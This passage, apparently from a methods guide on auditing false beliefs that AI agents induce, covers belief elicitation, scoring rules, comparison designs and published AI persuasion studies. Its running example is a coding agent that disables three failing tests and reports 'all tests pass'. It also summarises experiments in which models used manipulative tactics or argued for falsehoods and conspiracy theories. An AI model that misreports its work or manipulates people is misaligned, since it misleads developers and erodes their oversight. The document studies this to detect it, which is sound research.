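*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *u*′(1 − *q*²) / *u*′(1 − (1 − *q*)²))

where *u*′(*x*) is the value the person puts on a little extra money when they already have *x*. If extra money is always worth the same, the ratio is 1 and the report is honest. For a risk-averse person, extra money is worth more when the payment is low, so the ratio exceeds 1 whenever the report is above 0.5, and the report falls below the belief. For someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, a belief of 0.85 becomes a report of 0.78.

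Lowering the stakes reduces the distortion only for people who become relatively less risk-averse when less money is involved, and it makes the distortion worse for some others. Schlag and van der Weele proved that no formula that pays fixed sums of money can produce honest reports from everybody, whatever their attitude to risk. The auditor sees only the report, which depends on both the person's belief and their attitude to risk, and the auditor knows neither.

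The binarized rule avoids this problem because it has only two possible outcomes, winning the prize or not, so how much someone would enjoy a sum in between doesn't matter. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing should want the highest chance of getting it, and W(*q*) is highest for an honest report.

The auditor can use the rule without showing anyone a formula. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, told participants that a computer would draw two random numbers from 0 to 100. If the statement was true, participants won when their report was at least as high as one of the numbers. If it was false, they won when their report was lower than at least one of them. The chance that at least one of two draws falls below *q* is 1 − (1 − *q*)², so these instructions describe the same rule.

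The repair depends on people combining the chance that the statement is true with the chance of winning in each case, as in the last column of the table, and caring only about the resulting overall chance of winning. Someone who looks at the two middle columns separately may be more struck by the 27.75%.

### What people do when they see the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether the binarized rule produces honest answers in practice. This is usually hard to test because nobody knows what participants really believe, so Danz and colleagues told participants the probability they would be asked to report. Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned that the experimenters would choose a red or a blue urn at random, and that the chance of red was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They were then asked to report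 how likely red was, with an $8 prize at stake. Anyone who understood the task and wanted the prize should have repeated the number they had just read.

Each student did this in ten rounds. There were about 60 students in each version of the experiment, and everyone heard that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else they learned about the payment:

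- With full information, students saw their chance of winning for each urn as they moved the slider, and saw what they had earned after each round.
- Another group had the same information plus a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and any report.
- A third group saw no numbers about the payment at all.
- A version added later gave students a short verbal description of the procedure, again without numbers.

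Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed at all from the stated chance.

| What students saw | All false reports | When the stated chance was 50% | When it was not 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

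Students who saw the numbers behind the payment answered honestly less often than those who didn't, even when they had a calculator. Most of the false reports were far from the right answer, with an average distance of about 17 percentage points. When the stated chance was not 50%, 53.7% of the false reports under full information lay between that chance and 50%, while 32.6% moved towards the nearer extreme. This pull towards the middle disappeared in the groups that had the calculator or didn't see the numbers.

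The calculator's overall effect, a drop from 41.5% to 32.5%, could be due to chance. The difference between full information and no numbers is much too large to be chance, and a further version of the experiment confirms it. In that version, students began without numbers and saw their earnings at the end of each round. They made false reports 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% of the time in the last two.

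Risk aversion doesn't explain the pull toward 50%, since the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The table for the 0.85 developer suggests a better explanation. Moving from 0.85 to 0.7 raises the chance of winning in the bad case from 27.75% to 51%, and lowers it in the good case by less than 7 points. Someone who doesn't do the full calculation sees a large gain for a small loss. Several students said they had reasoned this way. One noticed that an answer of 50% won three times out of four whichever urn came up, mostly stayed there, and added, "When I felt daring, I would move my guesses a little bit". From the differences between the groups, Danz and colleagues estimate that when the stated chance was not 50%, the incentives caused about 62% of the false reports under full information. That 62% consists of roughly 25% from failing to combine the chances and 37%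 from something else about the payment.

They also ran a test without the question about beliefs. In it, 162 people chose from a menu of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each pair matching one possible report under the binarized rule. Participants knew that the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting in one decision and a 30% chance in the other. Most failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. At 20%, about half chose a pair closer to the middle of the menu than the best one, and about a fifth chose a pair farther from it. Unlike participants in the main experiment, these people had no hint about the best choice, but the result suggests that confusion about what "report your belief" means is unlikely to explain the false reports.

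In the same experiment, students also saw balls drawn from the chosen urn and updated their answers. This is less artificial than asking about known chances, and people might take more care over beliefs they have to work out. The distortion was smaller overall than for the known chances, but it went in the same direction. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of answers were exactly 50% under full information, against 2.9% without numbers.

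### What the pull towards 50% would do to an audit

This bias best hides confident false beliefs, which a belief audit is meant to find. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports moved on average 29% of the way to 50% when the stated chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. If readers of the coding agent's report behaved like those students, their average of 0.85 would be recorded as about 0.75, and the 0.30 from the people who saw the plain list as 0.33. The measured effect of the report would shrink from 0.55 to 0.42, and the squared error of the readers' average from 0.72 to 0.56.

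The auditor in this example would still notice that something was wrong. But an auditor who counts only people above 0.8 as "confidently misled" could miss nearly all of them, because a real belief of 0.9 would be reported as 0.78. A smaller effect could disappear. Danz and colleagues show this by repeating a well-known study of gender and competition, in which 142 students estimated their chance of having come first in a group of four. When students saw no numbers about the payment, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. An auditor comparing readers with a comparison group could miss a real difference in the same way and wrongly clear the agent.

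Correcting the answers afterwards is difficult. Danz and colleagues tried and failed to recover the missing gender gap from the distorted answers. Another approach is to ask each person about some events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, and use those answers to estimate how that person distorts their other answers. But Schlag and colleagues describe a study in which many people answered 0.5 for a whole range of known probabilities. If someone answers 0.5 for every probability from 0.4 to 0.7, researchers can't tell which belief in that range the answer reflects.

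Preventing the distortion is easier. The auditor can say truthfully that accurate answers give the best chance of winning, describe the draw in a sentence or two, and offer the details to anyone who asks. (In the version without numbers, one student out of 60 asked.) The auditor should also withhold the results until the last question has been answered, given what happened when students saw their earnings after each round. Danz and colleagues are reasonably uneasy about this advice, since an incentive is supposed to work because people respond to it. If people answer honestly only when they don't look closely at the payment, much of their honesty may come from the sentence asking for accuracy.

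They suggest asking a coarser question instead. An auditor who mainly wants to find confident false beliefs could let people choose between winning the prize if all 40 tests still run and winning it with a flat 80% chance. Anyone who thinks the tests are more than 80% likely to run should take the first option. A developer who believes 85% but takes the second gives up 5 percentage points of their chance of winning, over twice what they would lose by lowering a reported probability to 70%. To get an exact number, the auditor can offer a list of such choices, with the flat chance rising from 1% to 100%, and pay out on one row picked at random. Healy shows that this works as long as people choose the option they prefer on each row, which is a weaker assumption than the binarized rule needs.

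### Whether payment is needed at all

The simplest option is to pay everyone the same fee and ask them to be accurate. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, used a simple two-player game to compare unpaid answers with answers paid for under five schemes, which they call truth serums. The paid answers better predicted what the same person went on to do, but they were no more accurate, and their probabilities for all possible outcomes were no more likely to add up to 1. The working-paper version of *Belief elicitation* adds that the five schemes did not differ from one another.

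Equal accuracy is weaker support for unpaid answers than it seems, because the auditor wants to know what people believe, even when they are wrong. A misled developer who says 0.85 is being honest but inaccurate. A person's behaviour is probably a better sign of what they believe, and by that measure payment helped.

Burdea and Woon compared payment methods under conditions closer to those of an audit, with 470 people from an online labour market. One group got a flat 20 cents for each part of the task, and the others got a chance to win 40 cents, either under the binarized rule or under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. The latter works like the list of choices, except that people report a single number and the rule fills in their choice on every row. Participants first estimated probabilities, such as those of dice rolls. Their answers were exactly right 59.5% of the time with the flat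 fee, 61.6% under the binarized rule and 53.6% under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. These differences were not significant.

Payment mattered more when the questions were about facts, such as whether more Americans work in coal than in solar power. Under the binarized rule, answers of exactly 50% were about 8 percentage points less common than with the flat fee, and answers fell on the correct side of 50% more often. This is useful to an auditor, because a lazy answer of 50% from someone who believes 85% looks like healthy doubt. Healy and Kagel likewise list more noise and more default answers such as 50% as the drawbacks of not paying. Burdea and Woon left out most of the numerical detail about the payment because of the findings by Danz and colleagues, and this omission may be why the binarized rule did so well.

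The study took about 15 minutes under the binarized rule and 12 with the flat fee. A review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, which Burdea and Woon cite, classes the binarized rule as "very complex" and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method as a little less so. But Burdea and Woon's participants found the binarized rule easier. They answered 73% of comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt under that rule and 47% under the other method, though the two sets of questions were not identical. Skill with numbers affected accuracy far more than payment did. Other things being equal, people who scored low on a short probability quiz were exactly right about the dice and similar events 43 percentage points less often than those who scored high.

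The newest comparison, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), is less favourable to payment. It found that the binarized rule led to larger errors than simply asking, and took more time and effort. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method also reduced accuracy, but by less. Being good at probability helped people under that method but not under the binarized rule. The study measured beliefs that the researchers had induced, so it provides little evidence about lazy answers of 50% to factual questions, where Burdea and Woon had found a benefit.

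Paying for accuracy seems to make people's answers vary less but also to make them more biased. Schotter and Trevino describe an experiment by Armantier and Treich in which answers were less biased but varied more when the payments were only hypothetical. Bias matters more in an audit that averages many answers, because the auditor can reduce random variation by asking more people, while a pull towards 50% stays the same however many people answer. So a flat fee looks like a sensible default for a large online audit of people with no reason to mislead the auditor. Paying for accuracy is worthwhile when observers do have a reason, as a team that chose the agent might, or as partisans do when a fact embarrasses their side. It may also make observers more watchful than they normally are. If the budget allows, the auditor can assign people to the two schemes at random and compare the results.

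### Observers with something else at stake

Scoring rules are based on the assumption that a person has nothing at stake except the payment for their answer. Suppose an auditor also wants to see what developers do, and pays $10 for approving the agent's change if all 40 tests turn out to run, and nothing if they don't. The developer who believes 0.85 approves. If the answer about the tests also earns money under the quadratic rule, both payments are high if all the tests run and low if they don't. A cautious developer can reduce this risk by approving the change but claiming to be more doubtful about it than they are. The person with square-root satisfaction, who reported 0.78 when only the answer paid, would now report about 0.73.

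Economists call this hedging. It can distort the action too, because people may take a risk they would otherwise avoid if they can insure it with their answer. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, propose paying for either the action or the answer, chosen at random at the end. Only one of the two pays, so neither can insure the other. If this halves the expected payment for each, the experimenter can double the amounts.

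Blanco and colleagues then tested whether people hedge when they can. In their game, a first player could play safe and earn 10 points, or cooperate and earn 14 if the second player also cooperated but only 7 if not. Players also guessed how many of the others would cooperate as second player, and earned more for better guesses. Someone who cooperated could therefore hedge with a pessimistic guess. Players who earned money for both tasks cooperated no more often, and guessed no more pessimistically, than players whose payment depended on only one of them. A second test, framed as a financial investment, found no hedging either.

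Schlag and colleagues report that the published version of the study adds an important exception, which is that a sizable number of people hedged in a simpler coordination game where the chance to do so was obvious. Paying for one task at random costs nothing, so an auditor who pays for both actions and answers may as well do it. An auditor who asks several questions about one report may as well pay for a single randomly chosen answer, which stops people from balancing one answer against another.

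The remedy covers only payments the auditor controls. A developer whose own product will fail if the tests are disabled has a stake that a random draw cannot remove, and Schlag and colleagues cite proofs that no proper scoring rule exists for someone with an outside interest in the event. The auditor could instead ask developers on other projects who read the same report. They have no such stake, but they may also read the report less carefully than the product's own developer would.

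### Paying before anyone knows the truth

Every rule so far requires the ground truth. An auditor can normally establish it, because they picked a statement that the records can settle, but the investigation can take weeks, and online participants expect to be paid sooner. Schlag and colleagues describe two ways to pay people based on other people's answers instead.

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. Prelec reasoned that people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how many share it. If that is right, they expect their honest answer to be the "surprisingly common" one.

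Suppose 100 people read the coding agent's report and say whether all 40 tests still run. Seventy say yes, and 30 who opened the log say no. People typically predicted that 80% would say yes and 20% no. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "no" scores ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41 and "yes" scores ln(70/80) ≈ −0.13. (The full scheme also rewards good predictions.) The informed minority scores higher, even though the auditor never looked at the tests.

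Now suppose the report misleads nearly everyone. Ninety-nine people say yes and one says no, and people typically predicted that 95% would say yes. Each person who said yes earns ln(99/95) ≈ 0.04, while the one who said no, the only person who found the disabled tests, earns ln(1/5) ≈ −1.6. If that person suspects how the others will answer, they have a good reason not to report what they found.

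Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, has the same weakness. It turns each person's answer into a forecast of someone else's answer and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. To do this, the auditor has to know beforehand how well one person's answer predicts another's. Suppose that when one reader of a report answers yes, another reader also answers yes 80% of the time, and that when the first answers no, the other answers yes 40% of the time. A reader who says yes has in effect forecast an 80% chance that the next reader will say yes, and scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 if the next reader does and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 if not. A reader who says no has in effect forecast a 40% chance, and scores 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 if the next reader says yes and 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 if not.

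| Reader's real opinion | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| No | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Both kinds of reader earn more by answering honestly if the others do too. But if everyone else says yes, either because the report fooled them or because they agreed to, a yes earns 0.96 and a no earns 0.64. Schlag and colleagues note that honest answering is only one of the stable outcomes under this scheme.

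These methods pay people who hold a false belief, which is not a fault in itself, since the auditor wants misled readers to say honestly that they believe the tests all run. But the methods penalize the few readers who know that some tests don't run, and those readers are valuable to an audit because they show that the truth could be found. The methods also perform worst when a misleading report has fooled almost everybody. A high score can't replace the ground truth, because it measures how an answer compares with other people's answers. The auditor still has to find out whether the tests run before calculating anyone's belief error.

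In most audits, it is easier to mix settled statements with ones still under investigation and pay immediately for one of the settled ones, chosen at random. As long as people can't tell which are which, they should answer each one as if it might determine their payment.

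## Separating the agent's influence from ordinary error

An honest answer can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and first tested them on 90 students who got no advice. The students were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. On one question, about a canoe, only 19% were right. An auditor who asked people that question just after they had talked with an AI, and found four in five of them wrong, might easily blame the AI.

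The auditor needs to know what these people would have believed if the agent had behaved differently. Nobody can observe that directly, so the auditor has to estimate it from a comparison group.

### Three ways to estimate the effect

In the example of the 40 tests, readers of the coding agent's report gave a probability of 0.85 that all the tests still run, and people who saw only a plain list of its actions gave 0.30. Suppose the auditor had also asked everyone beforehand how likely it was that all 40 tests would still run once the agent had finished. The future readers of the report said 0.60 on average, and the future readers of the list said 0.55. (These numbers are invented too.) There are three ways to estimate what the report did:

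| Design | Calculation | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After only, two random groups | 0.85 − 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Before and after, report readers only | 0.85 − 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Before and after, two random groups | (0.85 − 0.60) − (0.30 − 0.55) | 0.50 |

The after-only design relies on random assignment, which makes the groups alike on average in experience, trust in agents and everything else that could affect their answers. It fails if people choose their own group, or if different kinds of people drop out of each group. For example, if sceptical developers abandon the survey when a report annoys them, those who remain will look more misled than the whole group was. The groups can also differ by chance, though larger groups tend to differ less.

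People assigned to an AI that tries to influence them may never encounter the attempt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to argue quietly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over the eight weeks, 40% of the people with the arguing chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues included them in the analysis and found that the chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Leaving them out would have undone the random assignment, since people who talk to a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from people who don't.

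To estimate the effect on people who did hear the arguments, one can divide the effect of assignment, 0.034, by the difference in exposure. Assignment raised the share who heard an argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07. This assumes that assignment affected attitudes only through those arguments.

At the end of the study, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation. It shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations compared with people who chatted about autumn, ten times the effect of the eight weeks. Making every observer in an audit read the agent's report is similar to giving them that final conversation. The audit then measures the report's effect on people who read it, which could be far larger than its effect on a team in which few people do.

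The before-and-after design needs only one group, but in the example it misses half of the effect. The list readers' belief fell from 0.55 to 0.30 because the list gave them information about the disabled tests that the report's readers never received. An agent can induce a false belief by preventing people from dropping one they already hold, and then their answers may not change at all.

The design can also overstate an effect, because people change their answers for other reasons. They hear news from colleagues, think again, or correct a careless first answer. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students answered the questions, discussed five of them with an AI advisor, and answered those five again. In the last conversation the advisor always argued against the student's first answer, and 79% of the students ended up agreeing with it. But the researchers had picked questions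 on which the students were very unsure, so many might have switched anyway. To allow for this, they assumed that someone with confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability

(1 − *c*) / 2

which averaged 40%. By this reckoning the advisor accounted for about 39 percentage points of the 79. The formula is a small observer model, and it takes the students' confidence ratings at face value. A group who answered twice without any advice would have tested it.

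Asking both groups before and after corrects for whatever would have changed people's answers anyway, and for differences the groups started with. However, subtracting the first answers can add noise. If answers vary equally at both times, with variance σ², and the correlation between a person's two answers is *r*, then the change in a person's answer has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*). That is smaller than σ² only if *r* is above 0.5. It is usually better to subtract just a fraction *b* of the starting difference:

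effect = (difference after) − *b* × (difference before)

Here *b* is the slope that best predicts later answers from earlier ones. The remaining variance is about σ²(1 − *r*²), which is never larger than σ². With *r* = 0.4, simple subtraction raises the variance by 20%, while this adjustment lowers it by 16%. If *b* is 0.4 in the example, the estimate is 0.55 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.53.

The main risk of the combined design is that the first question changes what people notice or believe. If the groups are not randomly assigned, the design also assumes that their beliefs would have changed by the same amount without the agent. That assumption is doubtful if one group consists of teams that chose the agent and the other of teams that rejected it.

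### What the comparison group should see

When the agent under audit carries out a task, the comparison group could see several different things. Suppose people who saw nothing give a probability of 0.55 that all 40 tests pass, while people who read an open report ("37 tests pass; I disabled the three that failed") give 0.05.

| What the comparison group saw | Their belief | Effect of the misleading report |
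| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| A plain list of actions | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| An open report of the same actions | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Comparing the report's readers with people who saw nothing tests whether the report left its readers worse informed. Here it did, since their average belief error is 0.85, compared with 0.55 for people who saw nothing. But a report that conceals something everybody was already wrong about would look harmless in this comparison. Studies of chatbots often give the comparison group a neutral conversation instead of nothing, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) did, so that both groups spend time chatting with an AI.

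The plain list shows what people could have learned from the evidence, but it differs from a report in length, tone and readability as well as content. Format can matter a great deal. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, full conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. If people skim a dull list, the comparison group will make errors unrelated to the agent, and the measured effect will be too small.

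The open report fits the definition of an induced false belief best, because it shows what people would have believed if the agent had described the same work differently. The auditor should change only the disputed passage and keep the style and length as similar as possible. The agent's actions must also stay the same, because if the agent in the comparison actually repairs the three tests, the statement becomes true and a belief of 0.85 is nearly right. Since the auditor writes the open report, they can make the effect look larger by making the disclosure more prominent. Adding a third group that reads the plain list guards against this.

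### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with a comparison group. The studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, this was their support for a policy, how they would split an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

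- Some talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Others talked to an AI with the same kind of goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- The comparison group turned over cards with written arguments, also selected to favour one side.

Afterwards everyone marked their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus, invest extra bonus money in their chosen strategy, or give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement. They could also ask to speak to a financial or health advisor.

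Akbulut and colleagues counted a view as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale that the person already favoured. For people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards, they separately counted how many switched sides. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
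| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI clearly did better than the cards on policy and much better on finance. In the health studies, the AI given just a goal strengthened fewer views than the cards did, and only the AI told to manipulate made more people switch sides than the cards did. Behaviour moved less than beliefs. The share of people who signed the petition rose from 34% with the cards to 39% and 40% with the two AIs, and the share who invested their bonus rose from 52% to 60% and 62%, but about 10% bought the supplement trial in every condition. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries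 on nearly every measure, so a result from one population may not hold in another.

A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the AI given only a goal. Yet the two AIs changed about the same number of minds on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more.

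These last correlations are hard to interpret because nobody assigned the cues at random. An AI may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look counterproductive. The model that counted the cues was also much less reliable on borderline cases, where it matched human labels only 57% of the time. Even so, manipulative language differed threefold while outcomes barely differed, which is a good reason not to judge an agent's influence from its wording alone.

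The studies are of limited use to an auditor looking for false beliefs because most of their questions had no true answer. Someone who comes to prefer the risky fund has been influenced, but there is no correct preference against which to measure their error. The materials would have allowed factual questions too. One sleeping tablet came with the information that 30% of users feel groggy the next morning, so the researchers could have asked participants for that figure after the conversation.

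The cards were also persuasive, especially in the health studies, where they were reviews from a focus group. In those studies, 46% of the people who read opposing cards switched sides, compared with 31% in the policy studies. With the manipulative AI, 55% switched on health, so the odds of switching were 1.4 times the odds with the cards. If the health cards had been only as persuasive as the policy cards, that ratio would have been 2.7. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strong baseline may partly explain why the AI seemed least effective on health. Their comparison measures how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does. To measure the AI's whole influence, an auditor would also need a group who neither read the cards nor talked to the AI.

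### Experiments in which the truth is known

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring false beliefs. The researchers paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with either a human, who earned money for persuading them, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

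| Quiz takers | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for a falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, 44.9% of people's answers were wrong, compared with 29.8% when people worked alone. Claude's net effect was therefore 15.1 percentage points, or about a third of the errors. Without the solo group, researchers might have attributed all the errors to Claude. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar effect, with accuracy falling from 75.3% to 57.8%.

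Every quiz taker saw both truthful and deceptive arguments, so experience with one kind could affect how they responded to the other. People followed Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on. After they had confidently kept a right answer despite Claude's advice, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Mixing true and false advice therefore probably made the persuaders look less misleading than they would have been in a single encounter. An auditor who shows each observer several reports from one agent could likewise underestimate how misleading that agent is.

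Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which a total of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. An automated fact check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so most of the increases made people's beliefs less accurate.

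Costello and colleagues did not include a group without a persuasive conversation because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. Random assignment still lets us attribute the total difference of 25.7 points between the two groups to the AI, but how much each kind of conversation contributed is less certain. If belief would have drifted upwards by *d* points anyway, the AI raised it by 13.6 − *d* in one group and lowered it by 12.1 + *d* in the other. A drift of 2 points would make these 11.6 and 14.1, and the two kinds of argument would no longer look equally strong. The earlier studies make a large drift unlikely, although the beliefs of people chosen for being undecided may be less stable than other people's.

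This gap matters less for a belief audit than it might seem, because an induced false belief is defined by what the agent could have done differently, and arguing the other way is one such alternative. But the size of the effect then depends heavily on which alternative is used for comparison, as it does with the open report.

The third experiment is the closest to the coding agent's "all tests pass". The AI had instructions to use only accurate arguments, and the fact check rated just 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracy theories as false. Belief still rose by about 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when a standard version of the model was free to invent evidence. The instruction reduced the rise partly because the AI sometimes refused to argue for the theory or argued against it. The remaining increase suggests that an AI can mislead people with selected facts, which a check of its individual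 statements would mostly miss.

### Cover stories and suspicion

To avoid putting participants on their guard, researchers often give them a *cover story*, an incomplete or false account of the study's purpose. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the finance studies that they were testing a new investment platform, and invented the charities that people in the policy studies could donate to. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) used a milder cover story, recruiting volunteers for research on "how people use AI writing tools", which was true but broader than the real hypothesis.

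An auditor should prefer the milder kind of deception, because developers who catch an auditor lying about the purpose of one survey will have good reason to distrust the next. Some warning may be unavoidable, since people have to consent. Jones and colleagues said in the consent form that the study involved some deception, and Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". If every group gets the same warning, the comparison remains fair, but it measures the agent's influence on people whom the warning has made more wary.

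A *suspicion check* asks people at the end what they thought was going on. It should come after all the belief questions, because it can plant the idea that something was wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* didn't even ask participants whether their partner was an AI, since most had more conversations to come. As with the belief questions, an open question ("What do you think this study was about?") should come first.

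Measures of suspicion also need a comparison group. Jones and colleagues asked students how likely the advisor's errors were to be honest mistakes, and how likely it was to have instructions to mislead. When the advisor had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, the average ratings out of 7 were 5.7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for instructions to mislead, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 when it had been right every time. The students were more suspicious of the inaccurate advisor, but they couldn't tell deceit from error, and many were somewhat suspicious of the accurate one too.

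The main analysis should include everyone, even people who became suspicious. The agent's behaviour may have caused their suspicion, and if so, dropping them would remove the least deceived people from one group and leave similar people in the other. A second analysis without them can show how much they affect the result.

### Answers meant to please the researcher

Participants sometimes guess what a study is looking for and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. A comparison group removes it only if both groups make the same guess. Someone who is asked about the tests after reading "all tests pass" may suspect a trick and give a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.85. The comparison group, which read the plain list, has less reason to suspect one.

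de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose to measure the problem by making it worse on purpose. The researcher tells some participants that the study expects high answers and others that it expects low ones. If these deliberate hints push people at least as hard as anything they might have guessed for themselves, the answer free of demand lies somewhere between the two results.

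Suppose report readers average 0.88 with a hint towards high answers and 0.80 with a hint towards low ones, while list readers average 0.33 and 0.26 with the same hints. The report's effect is then at least 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47 and at most 0.88 − 0.26 = 0.62, so the report would be misleading even at the lower figure.

In seven experiments with around 19,000 participants, de Quidt and colleagues found that the bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 standard tasks. *Can Humans Detect AI?* also cites a 2019 study by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. Demand effects are therefore probably modest in most online studies, but they could still obscure an effect as small as the 0.034 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues found.

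The method suits a belief audit less well than the economic games it was designed for. A hint that "we expect people to doubt that all the tests run" is also evidence about the tests, so a sensible reader may actually become more doubtful. The bounds would then include real changes of belief and be too wide. It also helps to have observers judge both true and false statements about the same report, because someone who wants to please the auditor has to work out a different answer for each.

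### Correcting the beliefs afterwards

A study that gives people false beliefs has to correct them afterwards. Jones and colleagues gave students a list of every question with its correct answer, and Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. Costello and colleagues also measured whether their correction worked. People whom the AI had persuaded of a conspiracy theory first read that it might have used false information, then talked to a second AI that had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim.

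In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. That is encouraging, but people gave the new rating right after learning that the AI had probably misled them, when they could guess unusually easily what answer the researchers hoped for. A rating some weeks later would be better evidence that the correction lasts.

Good corrections do not make every experiment acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements because they considered real harm to participants indefensible, and Costello and colleagues had people write mock social media posts instead of publishing anything. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test higher-stakes cases ethically, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. The experiments are therefore most informative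 about beliefs that do little harm if wrong, and effects on more serious beliefs could be larger or smaller.

An auditor of a deployed agent doesn't have to induce false beliefs, because the agent may already have done so. But the auditor may know about the three disabled tests while the developers are still preparing to release the code. Waiting for more answers would improve the estimate but could let the release go ahead. If the release could do damage, the auditor should tell the developers at once and collect the remaining answers from people on other projects, using a copy of the report. Those people also need the correction, including those who saw only the plain list and still thought there was a 30% chance that all 40 tests ran.

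## How asking changes beliefs and behaviour

Suppose an auditor interrupts a developer's review of the coding agent's work and asks how likely it is that all 40 of yesterday's tests still run. The developer, who hadn't thought about it, answers 0.85 and then opens the log to check. The developer finds the three disabled tests and rejects the change. The auditor's question measured a false belief but also led the developer to correct it. If the auditor asks again at the end of the review, the answer will be close to 0 and the agent's report will look harmless.

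*Reactivity* is a change in people's beliefs or behaviour caused by asking about them. People may report their beliefs accurately, but those beliefs differ from the ones they would have held if nobody had asked. Distorted answers are a separate problem. For example, Zihlmann (2026) found in *Compressed Beliefs* that the beliefs people report depend partly on an uninformative default suggested by the question's design, in settings from the laboratory to sports betting and official inflation expectations.

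### What a question does to the person who hears it

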